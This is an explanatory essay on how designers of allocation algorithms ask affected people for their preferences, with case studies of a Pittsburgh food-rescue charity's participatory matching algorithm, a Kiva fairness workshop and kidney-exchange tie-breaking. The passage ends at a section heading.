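# Eliciting affected people's preferences in decisions about automated systems

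## What it means to ask the people a system affects

Public agencies, charities and companies use software to help allocate donated food, kidneys for transplant, school places and caseworkers' time. Some of them, and many researchers, have asked the people affected how the software should behave. This is called preference elicitation, a term that covers any procedure that gets people to express what they want in a form that can inform a decision. Examples include surveys, votes, interviews, design workshops and statistical models that learn from a person's past choices.

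412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops, caterers and wholesalers, and its volunteers drive it to pantries, shelters and other organisations. Suppose a supermarket offers twenty crates of vegetables. One pantry is five minutes away, and another is half an hour away in a poorer neighbourhood that receives fewer donations. An engineer can compute both routes and estimate how many households each pantry feeds, but she cannot calculate how much extra driving time the poorer neighbourhood's need justifies asking of a volunteer.

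Lee, Kim and Lizarondo (2017), in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, presented people with three candidate rules for software that would take over the charity's matching. The efficient rule sends each donation to the nearest organisation that is open and needs it. The equal rule draws at random from all such organisations, with the same odds for each. The equity rule also draws at random, but gives better odds to organisations in greater need. All three are simple to program. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), who went on to design the charity's algorithm with its stakeholders, point out in *WeBuildAI* that optimisation alone cannot settle the balance between efficiency and fairness, because a person has to define what the software optimises. Agreement on principle does not help much either, because people who all favour fairness still disagree about the metric, the threshold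 and how much efficiency to give up.

### Who is affected

An affected stakeholder is anyone whose interests a system's behaviour affects, whether or not that person uses the system. The term "stakeholder" comes from management theory, where R. Edward Freeman introduced it in 1984. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, distinguish a wide sense of the term from a narrow one. The wide sense includes everyone who can affect an organisation's purpose or is affected by its pursuit of that purpose, while the narrow sense includes only those without whose support the organisation would not exist. Using the narrow sense, the Pittsburgh charity would consider its donors and volunteers first, and only the wide sense would include the family that eats the vegetables.

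Direct stakeholders use or operate the system. They include the charity's manager, who accepts or overrules a recommendation, and the volunteer who answers a call on the phone app. Indirect stakeholders, like the family at the pantry, are affected by the system without using it. In *Which Humans?*, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) argue for involving both groups, using a harsher example from child welfare agencies. A caseworker consults an algorithm about where to place a child, and the foster child and foster family live with the placement.

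Indirect stakeholders tend to be harder to reach. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo interviewed pantry clients for only about fifteen minutes each, while the clients waited their turn at the pantry. They interviewed donors and volunteers for about half an hour each, and the manager for three hours over two sessions.

One person can also have several stakes in a system at once. *The Jiminy Advisor*, by Liao, Pardo and colleagues, uses the example of self-driving cars. As pedestrians, people would prefer that a car hit a wall and kill its one passenger rather than kill several people on foot, but they would rather not buy such a car. If a questionnaire doesn't specify which role respondents should answer from, nobody will be able to interpret their answers.

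### Standing, measurement and aggregation

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) examines proposals to have AI systems act on the aggregate ethical views of society. He argues that society has no single aggregate view, because the aggregate depends on three choices that designers have to make before they ask anyone.

The first is standing, which a person has when a decision must take their views or interests into account. Baum's running example is again a self-driving car. Going faster suits the occupants, while going slower saves energy and spares everyone else some pollution. He cites a study in which the car's programming shifted its energy efficiency per mile by 13%. If designers have the car learn its habits from its occupants, they give standing only to the occupants. Baum then discusses groups that elections leave out or cannot reach, including children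 (about a quarter of humanity is under 15), animals, and future generations, who could vastly outnumber everyone now alive. A designer who never thinks about these groups has still chosen to leave them out.

Measurement is the procedure that draws out each person's view. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A designer who records her driving will conclude that she wants speed, while one who gives her a questionnaire will conclude that she wants to save fuel. Either could claim to have found her true view. Different methods can give very different results. Economists use a discount rate to express how much less people value a future gain than a present one. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that found rates from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which the future does not matter at all. Some of this variation reflects what the studies asked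 about (money in some, health in others), but Baum attributes much of it to the method of asking.

The format of a question can also limit what people are able to express. A pairwise comparison has the respondent choose between two options. It is quick to answer, but the respondent cannot indicate that they dislike both. Delgado, Yang and colleagues raise the same worry about rankings in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), because technical experts often draw up the list in advance and a participant may want something that is not on it.

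Some stakeholders cannot answer, so measuring their preferences requires a proxy, which is a person, institution or model that represents someone who is absent or cannot speak. Baum thinks a proxy may be the only option for future people, whom nobody can survey, observe or scan. Project teams also use proxies for more ordinary reasons, mostly lack of time. Delgado and colleagues found educators standing in for children, actors for patients, and company employees for customers of similar background. They also found algorithmic proxies, statistical models that participants train on their own choices and that then vote in their place. Such a model reflects the participant's values at the time of training and does not update if those values change.

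Aggregation is the rule that turns many people's answers into one decision or ranking. Suppose that nine people in Pittsburgh rank the three rules for donated food like this:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | nearest | equal chance | by need |
| 3 | by need | equal chance | nearest |
| 2 | equal chance | by need | nearest |

The same nine people's rankings produce a different winner under each of three counting methods. "Nearest" wins if only first choices count, with four. "By need" wins a run-off between the two leaders by five to four, because the two people whose favourite has dropped out prefer it to "nearest". "Equal chance" wins if the options are compared two at a time, beating "nearest" by five to four and "by need" by six to three.

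Comparing options two at a time can also fail to produce a winner. If three people rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every option loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Baum considers asking people how strongly they feel as well as how they rank the options, but he finds difficulties with this solution. Someone then has to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, and some people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything else. The result also depends on how often each person is counted. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, however often they did so, and a persistent minority taught it obscenities.

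Baum argues that designers cannot leave all of these choices to the public, because a vote on who gets to vote needs an electorate of its own. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to grant it. He concludes that designers cannot avoid making ethical decisions themselves by consulting society, and he seems plainly right. His argument has less force against someone who simply thinks that affected people deserve a say. Baum grants that asking people can reduce how far designers impose their own views, and that may be all such a person wants.

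### Reasons for asking

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues give several reasons to involve stakeholders. People know things about their own needs that designers do not. They can also work out what a word like "fair" should mean in their own setting, which ought to make the outcome fairer. Involving them can also give a policy legitimacy, which roughly means that the people under it have good reason to support it. Delgado and colleagues divide the field's motives for participation into instrumental ones, which value it because it leads to better results, and normative ones, which hold that including the affected people is the right thing to do.

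Improving a system and winning acceptance for it are different reasons to consult the people it affects, and pursuing one does not guarantee the other. In Boston, policymakers and developers produced software to schedule school start times in a way that would reduce racial disparities, but the community pushed back and the city never adopted it. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues attribute the failure to neglect of values and constraints that mattered to the people concerned. The software lacked both the local knowledge and the legitimacy it needed to survive. A consultation may also win acceptance for a system without improving it, and Delgado and colleagues point out that a "better" outcome may just mean more profit or legitimacy for the designers.

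Baum finds a conflict between two reasons for asking many people, and better consultation would not remove it. One reason is that crowds often judge better than individuals. "Better" needs a standard, and the argument is circular if that standard is the crowd's own opinion, so anyone who relies on the wisdom of crowds has already chosen an ethical standard from outside the crowd. The other reason is that everyone has a right to a say, and people who hold this view want designers not to choose such a standard. The two positions recommend different things when a large part of the public wants something cruel. They may also differ over tampering, the subject of *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024). If someone can deliberately shift society's aggregate values, the AI systems that follow those values will shift too.

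The reason for asking also affects whom to ask. Someone seeking knowledge might learn more from a few experienced pantry directors than from a thousand residents, but legitimacy requires asking the residents, including those who have never thought about delivery routes.

### UTOPIA and Arnstein's ladder

Participatory design means designing a system together with the people who will use it or be affected by it, and sharing the decisions with them. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues date it to Scandinavia in the 1960s. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, trace it to projects that researchers ran with Scandinavian trade unions in the late 1970s. By then automation was spreading from routine factory and office tasks to skilled trades, and concern was growing that computers would replace people or take the skill out of their work.

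The best-known of the union projects is UTOPIA, which ran in the first half of the 1980s. Researchers in Sweden and Denmark worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union on computer tools for newspaper typographers, whose craft of making up pages by hand was disappearing. Hardly any typographer had seen such a machine, so a survey would have yielded little. The team instead built cheap mock-ups, using cardboard boxes for some of the equipment, and the typographers acted out laying out a page and said where the design got in their way. The researchers learned the trade while the typographers learned what a computer might do for it, a process that Elmqvist and colleagues call mutual learning and count among the core principles of the tradition. They contrast the "tool perspective" of these researchers, in which a skilled worker controls the technology, with a "system perspective", in which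 the technology constrains the worker. UTOPIA's typographers formed many of their preferences during the project, whereas using a questionnaire means assuming that the preferences already exist. Unlike survey respondents, the typographers also had the backing of a union.

A thorough process does not necessarily give people much power. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in American federal housing policy, ranked participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens have. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or correct their attitudes. She groups the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because people may hear and speak but nobody is obliged to act on what they say. Real power begins with partnership, in which citizens negotiate with officials.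 It increases with delegated power, in which citizens have the deciding say over a plan, and is greatest with citizen control. If the Pittsburgh charity announced its delivery rule to the pantries, that would be informing. Surveying them would be consultation, the fourth rung, as would a careful survey of ten thousand people. Giving the pantries most of the seats on a committee that sets the rule would be delegated power.

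Delgado and colleagues use a scale similar to the ladder, with four modes in which organisers consult stakeholders, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the process. They don't treat the scale as a ranking of merit, and they say explicitly that ownership need not be the right goal for every project.

### What participants get to decide

Delgado and colleagues applied their scale to 80 research papers that reported participatory methods in AI design, and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. In 68 of the 80 projects, the team elicited preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, and 57 of those 68 teams engaged their participants only once. Every project let people shape the user interface, but only 8 let them influence the model, for instance which features it uses, what it optimises or where it sets a decision threshold. None let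 participants rule out AI as the solution, but a project whose participants had rejected AI would be unlikely to appear in a search for papers on AI design.

The interviewed researchers mostly wanted to do more, and blamed deadlines, funding and their employers' priorities. One conceded that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought that was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, arguing that a token exercise can crowd out a serious one, which is part of what critics mean by "participation-washing".

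A newer collection looks more encouraging in some respects. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) assembled a public atlas of 131 participatory AI projects and recorded every stage at which people took part, so one project can count under several stages. People took part in problem formulation, which fixes what the system is for, in 85 projects. They took part in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57, but in model training in only 16 and in model development in 9. Mushkani classes 39 projects as community-led and 6 as public consultation.

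This share is much higher than in the earlier survey, where only 8 of 80 projects involved people to help shape the system's scope and purpose. Much of the gap probably comes from how projects were selected. Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed a mechanism through which stakeholders could influence decisions, and excluded those that had only run user tests. Delgado and colleagues included any paper that described design work with participatory techniques. The atlas therefore leaves out many projects on the lower rungs of Arnstein's ladder, and its 85 out of 131 cannot be used to estimate how often people help to define problems in general.

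Mushkani also warns against reading the collection as a census. The searches mainly covered English- and German-language sources, and 71 of the 131 records come from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya. Projects with a legal duty to disclose, or with communications staff, are easier to find than equally important local ones that left no searchable trace.

The two collections, though assembled differently, show similarly low figures for participation in model building, with 8 of 80 projects in one and 16 and 9 of 131 in the other. Cost and scale may partly explain this. Elmqvist and colleagues regard them as insurmountable for any community that wants to help train the largest models. But a model that ranks pantries for a food charity is small, and explaining the design is the bigger obstacle there. Several researchers interviewed by Delgado and colleagues said that participants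 could not judge design choices until someone had explained what those choices would do.

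## Food donations in Pittsburgh: models that vote for their owners

On a busy day, each dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue had to place more than 100 donations by hand. Dispatchers tended to pick organisations they remembered from recent deliveries, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations, which the charity had not planned. It wanted software to lighten the dispatchers' work and spread the food more fairly, but the staff were unsure how to weigh fairness against driving distance. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year asking the people involved, using a method called WeBuildAI. Each participant built a small statistical model of their own judgement. For every donation, each model would rank the possible recipients, and a voting rule would combine the rankings into one list for the dispatcher.

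### The participants and the eight factors

The 23 participants were all three of the charity's employees who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organisations. The other participants, apart from the employees, had replied to an email that the charity sent to its contact list. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who filled in a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree.

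The participants did not start from a blank page. In the earlier interviews by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, the charity's stakeholders had said what they thought mattered in a fair allocation, and the researchers kept the factors that came up most often and for which reliable data existed. There were eight:

- the travel time between donor and recipient;
- the number of clients the recipient serves each month;
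- the poverty rate in the clients' neighbourhood;
- the median household income there;
- access to fresh and healthy food there;
- the number of weeks since the recipient's last donation;
- the number of donations it received in the past three months;
- whether the food is common (bread or produce) or less common, such as meat and dairy.

The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because they feared that participants would use them to guess the clients' race, gender or age and discriminate accordingly. But this also meant that a participant who thought a shelter should come before an after-school programme could not build that preference into a model.

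### From fifty choices to a set of weights

In the first session, which lasted an hour, each participant answered 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons. For each one, a web application generated two recipients with random values for the factors, and the participant thought aloud while choosing which should get the donation.

To turn these choices into a model, the researchers used the Thurstone-Mosteller model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone and the statistician Frederick Mosteller. It assumes that a person attaches a utility to each option and picks the option with the higher one. Utility here means how much good the participant thinks the donation would do, and has nothing to do with the participant's own benefit. The model writes it as a weighted sum of the option's features plus a random error:

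utility of x = β·x + error

Here x is the list of features and β is the participant's list of weights. The error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and it allows for the fact that people do not always answer alike. When someone compares x with y, the difference between two independent errors is also normal, with standard deviation √2σ. The chance that the person chooses x over y is therefore

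Φ(β·(x − y)/(√2σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the two weighted sums are equal, the formula gives Φ(0), or 50%.

An invented volunteer cares about only two features, travel time and poverty. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 60 minutes or a poverty rate of 60%, and σ is 1. Her weight on travel time is −2 and her weight on poverty is 3. One pantry is 30 minutes away in a neighbourhood with 45% poverty, and another is 5 minutes away in a neighbourhood with 15%. The gap in poverty is half the scale, which adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 in favour of the distant pantry. The extra 25 minutes subtract 2 × 25/60, or about 0.83. Dividing the remaining 0.67 by √2 gives 0.47, and Φ(0.47) is about 0.68, so the model predicts that she would send the food to the distant pantry about 68% of the time. If her weight on travel time were −4, the chance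 would drop to about 45%.

The weights also show how much extra driving a higher poverty rate justifies. With weights of −2 and 3, a rate ten percentage points higher justifies 15 more minutes. The comparisons can reveal this figure even for people who have never put a number on it themselves.

To fit a model, the software starts from the participant's answers and adjusts the weights until the model matches those answers as closely as possible. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues also tried curved functions, decision trees and a neural network, but plain weighted sums predicted best with so few answers per person and were the easiest to explain. Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones. A single weight on size can't represent that preference, because it can only favour larger organisations or smaller ones. A quadratic version captured it but predicted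 slightly less well overall, so the researchers kept the plain weighted sums.

In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to different values of each factor. A recipient with high poverty might earn 30 points, and one an hour's drive away might earn none. Participants then tried their rules on three to five comparisons and adjusted them. Writing rules changed some participants' views. One volunteer had favoured larger organisations in some comparisons and smaller ones in others, and decided while assigning points that size should not matter. Afterwards, 13 participants answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

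### When two models of one person disagree

Fifteen people completed all the individual sessions. Fourteen answered 50 new comparisons, and all fifteen saw their two models as graphs labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y". A researcher went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answers. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose the rule they had written.

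The learned models agreed with the fresh answers more often overall, but the test favoured them because its questions had the same format as their training questions. Many participants had also worked on the learned model last, so it reflected their latest thinking.

R2, who directed a shelter and food pantry, chose his own rule over his learned model, even though the model matched 90% of his new answers and the rule matched 76%. He thought that policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. His position is coherent, because the 90% measures agreement with those same answers and so gave him no reason to change his mind. Judging a preference model by its predictive accuracy favors a person's choices over their principles.

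F3, one of the charity's employees, built two models based on different priorities. Pairwise questions reminded her of real deliveries, and the model trained on her answers gave most weight to operational matters like travel time. When she assigned points by hand, she gave more weight to poverty and income. The second model appealed to her because it would push her beyond her operational habits, but she chose the first because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues suggest that people think more abstractly when they write rules and so focus on ideals, while concrete cases bring out feelings and practical constraints.

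*Participatory Algorithmic Management*, a later study by Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), makes that explanation look too simple. It adapted the method for work schedules with 25 shift workers, mostly from fast food and retail, and included interviews with 3 scheduling managers. Workers first rated the importance of features such as total weekly hours or having weekends free. They then answered about 30 pairwise comparisons on their own schedules and about as many on which colleague should get a shift. The comparisons about colleagues lowered the weight of reliability and performance and made some features related to need, such as having received fewer hours than requested, relatively more important. F3 had moved the other way, from need towards operations. The format of the question evidently affects the answer, but concrete questions do not always make people more hard-headed, so a correction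 cannot assume that they do.

The shift workers' reactions also raise the question of whether elicitation finds preferences or helps to create them. One worker, W19, first rated total hours and a steady number of working days as most important. The learned model ranked working only on weekdays first and total hours second from last. She agreed with the model and said the exercise had shown her what really mattered. Lee, Nigam and colleagues call this preference discovery, and find it plausible because shift workers rarely get a say in their schedules and may never have had a reason to work out what they want.

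The models' accuracy is a reason for some caution. The learned models of schedule preferences predicted workers' choices only about 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing, while the models of fairness between colleagues reached 84%. Even so, 15 of the 25 workers chose the learned schedule model over their own ratings, and 21 chose the learned fairness model. The researchers note that workers looked at the weights more than at the accuracy. Some workers may have recognised their own preferences in the weights, while others may have accepted a plausible description from a model that had learned very little, and their agreement afterwards does not show which. People's answers can also change when they are asked the same question on another day, which researchers have studied most closely for kidney allocation.

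### Adding up the rankings

WeBuildAI combines the models' rankings with the Borda rule. If there are m options, a voter gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to their second, and so on down to 0 for the last. The option with the most points wins. In an example from Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, one of two voters ranks three options a, b, c and the other ranks them b, c, a. Option a gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, b gets 1 + 2 = 3, and c gets 0 + 1 = 1, so b wins.

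Without c, the first voter still prefers a to b and the second still prefers b to a, so each option gets one point and b's win becomes a tie. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a condition that rules this out, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two. In Pittsburgh the set of options changes with every donation, because the software has to drop pantries that are closed or cannot take that kind of food. Under Borda, whether pantry c is open can therefore affect whether the food goes to a or to b.

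This is a real defect, but other voting rules have defects too. Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can satisfy this condition and respect unanimous preferences only if it copies one person's ranking. There is also a reason to let c count. The second voter placed c between b and a, which suggests that she prefers b to a more strongly than the first voter prefers a to b. Borda uses the number of options in between as a rough measure of that strength. The measure is less reliable when the options listed depend on opening hours than when they are a fair sample of what could have been on the list.

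Adding up the utilities in the personal models, instead of converting them to ranks, would give unjustified extra influence to people who answered more consistently, because their fitted weights are larger relative to the noise. The researchers chose Borda because it is simple and because some of them had shown in earlier work that it works well when the rankings are noisy estimates of what voters really think.

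Participants mostly liked the Borda rule. Five appreciated that every organisation received a score, and four thought it embodied democratic values. But three had difficulty thinking of any alternative, including R2, who said he was "okay with it" for that reason. The participants' approval shows that they found Borda acceptable, but it is little evidence of whether they would have preferred it to another rule.

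A more recent criticism is that, over many donations, a minority whose models rank recipients differently from the rest can lose repeatedly, even if each vote looks fair. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) tests a proportional version of Borda, which picks a winner and then reduces the weight of each type of voter according to how much they contributed to that win. Those who got less of what they wanted then have more influence on the next pick. The test data include 19 voters from the Pittsburgh project. On versions of the data cut down to the two features on which voters diverged most, the proportional rule did 3 to 10 times better than ordinary Borda. Those versions deliberately exaggerate the disagreement, because the choice of rule matters little when voters are alike, so the result applies more to divided communities than to this charity. All three managers in the shift-work study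 similarly wanted to rotate whose preferences the schedule satisfied.

### Who gets how many votes

The researchers asked participants whether everyone's opinion should count equally. All but one said that it should depend on a person's role, and the researchers averaged the weights that participants proposed. They divided each group's share evenly among its members, which gives the following individual shares (arithmetic from the reported figures):

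| Group | Participants | Group's share of the vote | Share per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

Each employee's vote therefore counted about five times as much as that of someone at a pantry, and more than eight times as much as a donor's. Participants explained these weights mostly by how much each group knew. The staff manage the whole operation and see all of it, while donors have no part in it after they hand over the food. Almost everyone, including the donors themselves, gave donors the lowest weight or tied them for lowest.

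Deferring to knowledge makes sense if the aim is a better-informed decision, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that people deserve a say because a decision affects them. The participants, including staff, also set the voting weights themselves, which is Baum's problem of who gets to decide who votes. Staff had the most votes, and their models tended to put travel time and the date of the last donation well above everything else, while the other three groups gave roughly equal importance to every factor except the size of the organisation. One volunteer, V6, noticed that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair because the group had built it together, but she trusted the charity less afterwards.

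Seeing one another's models also corrected some assumptions, a benefit that a charity could get without letting the models vote. The staff had expected volunteers to care most about short drives. Some did, but others gave the needs of recipient organisations as much weight as travel time. One employee concluded that the charity had probably been hearing only from the volunteers who complained. The employees also found that they disagreed with one another, as some favoured mid-sized organisations and others favoured large ones.

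### What the algorithm would have done, and what the charity did

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tested the combined algorithm on records of 1,760 donations the charity had handled between March and August 2018. The test used all 23 personal models, including those of the eight people who had left before the end. The researchers compared the algorithm's choices with the dispatchers' actual choices and with a random draw among eligible organisations.

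The algorithm spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers had. The median organisation received four donations instead of two, and the largest number for any organisation fell from 59 to 20. On the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone receives the same amount and 100 means that one organisation receives everything, the dispatchers scored 68, the algorithm 42 and the random draw 32. The half of the organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations, up from 5%. The food also went to poorer neighbourhoods, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3% and a median income of $40,275 instead of $42,255. The median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Both fairness and distance could improve because the dispatchers had not been minimising distance.

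These are good results, but the simulation made the algorithm's task easier than real dispatching. It excluded organisations that were closed or did not take the type of food, and applied few other practical constraints. Real dispatchers also have to find an organisation that answers the phone and has fridge space, so their uneven record may partly reflect who was available.

The comparison also cannot show how much the 23 voters' participation improved the algorithm. Two of the eight factors record past donations, and any rule that favours organisations with few recent donations will spread food more evenly. A fairer test would have compared the voting models with a rule that used the same factors but weights chosen by the researchers alone. Without that test, the simulation shows only that an algorithm with these factors can outperform tired dispatchers.

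In the planned system, a dispatcher would still make the final choice from the top twelve organisations. The screen would show each organisation's Borda score and its average ranking by each stakeholder group. Nearly all participants wanted a person to stay in charge, since a dispatcher might know, in F3's example, that somebody at a particular place "loves peaches". The researchers said in 2019 that they would deploy the system next.

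The charity seems to have ended up with something simpler. Food Rescue Hero is the software platform that 412 Food Rescue and its partner organisations use. According to its account, *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, dispatchers still routed every rescue in 2023. The platform later introduced Suggested Nonprofits, a tool that grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee and Jonathan Lynn. It removes organisations that are closed or cannot accept the food, then ranks the rest, moving up those that are near the donor or have not received anything for a while. The lead dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue praises it for helping staff spread donations to newer and underserved organisations. The account gives no indication that the tool uses votes from people's personal models.

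The staff's models had weighted distance and time since the last donation most heavily. The tool leaves out the poverty and food-access measures that mattered most to V6. Food Rescue Hero says this is because data on food insecurity have geographical gaps and would work for some partner organisations but not others. That may well be the whole explanation, but the project's participants agreed that need should count, and the tool that reached the dispatchers has no direct measure of it.

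Other research at the charity has focused on volunteers. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes an algorithm to reduce the uncertainty of relying on volunteers for deliveries. *RescueLens* (2025) presents a tool, now in use at the charity, that uses a language model to sort volunteers' feedback and suggest which donors and recipients the staff should follow up with. In tests, it found 96% of the problems volunteers had reported, and 71% of the problems it flagged were real. The tool gives volunteers a continuing way to be heard about problems on their routes, though they have no vote on where the food goes.

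### The people who ate the food

No client of a pantry or shelter built a model. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues give three reasons. Recipient organisations do not display where their food comes from, so clients seldom know, and they lack the experience to judge how a matching rule affects everyone involved. Staff at the recipient organisations know their clients and could represent them. For privacy reasons, the charity had no contact details for clients, many of whom may not have regular access to email or a phone.

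Limited knowledge is a weak reason to restrict clients' say. The comparisons asked who should receive food, given facts about poverty, distance and recent deliveries, and a client can have a view on that without knowing how the charity runs its dispatch. Participants also learned about the problem by answering questions, which the researchers count as one of the benefits of the method. Donors got a vote even though they and other participants thought donors had little to do with what happened after the pick-up.

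Using staff as proxies is more defensible, and it seems to have worked on the most obvious point, since every participant's model favoured areas with more poverty and worse access to food. But pantry employees also have to run their pantries, so they may care about the size of deliveries or the work of sorting them in ways that clients do not. The eight proxies were also an odd sample. One worked at an animal shelter, and five of the other seven worked for organisations in neighbourhoods with poverty rates between 5% and 20%, below the average of 23% for the charity's recipients. People in the poorest neighbourhoods, and people whose pantries hardly ever got a delivery, had few representatives who knew their situation first-hand.

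Without contact details, the researchers would have struggled to hold four or five sessions with clients over a year, but they could still have asked clients for their views at pantries. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo had already interviewed some clients waiting there, as part of the study that produced the eight factors. So clients may have had a little influence on which factors the models considered, but they had no say in how the factors were weighted. Paying clients to spend an hour making comparisons at a pantry would have been a reasonable next step. The researchers acknowledged the gap and planned to include clients in the next version, with educational material and targeted recruitment.

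Seven years later, a project at Kiva consulted a narrower range of people. Kiva is an American non-profit through which people lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world, and its recommendation software influences which borrowers a lender sees. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held three workshops on how Kiva could tell whether those recommendations were fair. The participants were nine Kiva employees from five departments. No borrowers or lenders took part, nor did anyone from the local institutions that arrange the loans, which are in roughly the same position as the pantries in Pittsburgh.

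The researchers chose employees because employees will decide what Kiva does next, and because different departments know different outside groups. They could not recruit lenders because, for privacy reasons, they had no access to lenders' information. They also cite logistical, linguistic and ethical difficulties with recruiting borrowers, of whom Kiva has had 6 million in 79 countries. These obstacles are more serious than the ones in Pittsburgh. The workshops also had a more modest aim, producing indicators for a dashboard that employees can discuss without giving anyone's preferences a direct vote in the software.

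Even so, the discussions show how a proxy's view can differ from that of the people it represents. One of the most popular indicators of fairness was lender conversion, the number of lenders who return to lend again. Employees argued that this helps borrowers, because more returning lenders means more funded loans. That is probably true of borrowers as a group, but Kiva also needs returning lenders as a business, and one employee admitted that attracting lenders in this way means "privileging some loans over others". Another observed that lenders are likely to pick a borrower whose photograph is a clear close-up of a smiling face, and thought this unfair. Borrowers whose loans went unfunded might have other views on both issues.

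Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues suggest reaching borrowers through local partners and community organisations, or letting people contribute indicators remotely and in their own time. They warn that doing this carelessly would overrepresent the most vocal or available people. The Pittsburgh project also had this problem, because it relied on people who answered an email and could spare several hours.

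## Kidney allocation: whether people's answers are stable enough to use

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs trade donors. If Ann's husband can give to Ben and Ben's sister can give to Ann, both patients get a transplant. Trades rarely involve more than three or four pairs, because all the operations have to happen at once so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. An altruistic donor with no patient of their own can also start a chain of transplants. A large pool allows far more combinations than a person could search, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms. Each possible transplant has a weight, and the algorithm looks for the set of trades with the highest total. Committees usually choose the weights,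 often by a process that outsiders cannot follow. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align With Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to derive the weights from ordinary people's moral judgements instead.

### Breaking ties between patients

The researchers first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, to name four characteristics of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Eighty named age as something to consider, 53 named behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, and 44 named general health. Only 18 mentioned whether the patient has dependants. The researchers acknowledge that using age as an example in the instructions probably raised its count.

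The researchers kept the top three characteristics and gave each two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values make eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 workers went through all 28 pairs and chose which patient in each should get the only available kidney. The survey took seven minutes on average and paid a dollar.

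To turn the choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the model behind the Pittsburgh food project. It gives each profile i a positive score p, and the chance that a randomly selected respondent prefers i to j is

p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored highest, at 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that 1/1.236, or about 81% of respondents, would choose the healthy patient. A healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored 0.070, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

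These scores reflect respondents' preferences between patients, not the value of a life. The patient with cancer scored 0.236 because few respondents preferred that patient. No respondent said that saving this patient was a quarter as important, or compared saving two patients with saving three. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, counting every patient equally. Among the solutions of that size, it then picks the one with the highest total score. Three elderly heavy drinkers would still come before two healthy 30-year-olds. But if a patient could trade donors with either of two others, and one of them had to be left out, the algorithm would use the scores to choose between them.

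The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. Although the scores were used only to break ties, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one, whereas every profile had roughly the same chance without the scores. Most of this difference fell on pairs who already had the worst odds, either because the patient has blood type O and can take only a type O kidney, or because the donor has type AB and can give only to AB patients.

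The exact scores had little effect on the matches. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the algorithm matched each profile about as often as before. An error in the survey would therefore affect many patients only if it changed the order of the profiles.

Freedman and colleagues say they do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Two values are too few for a characteristic like age, the online workers may not represent the general population, and they received no expert advice on, for instance, the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept and say that a real version would need patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part.

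### The public or the patients

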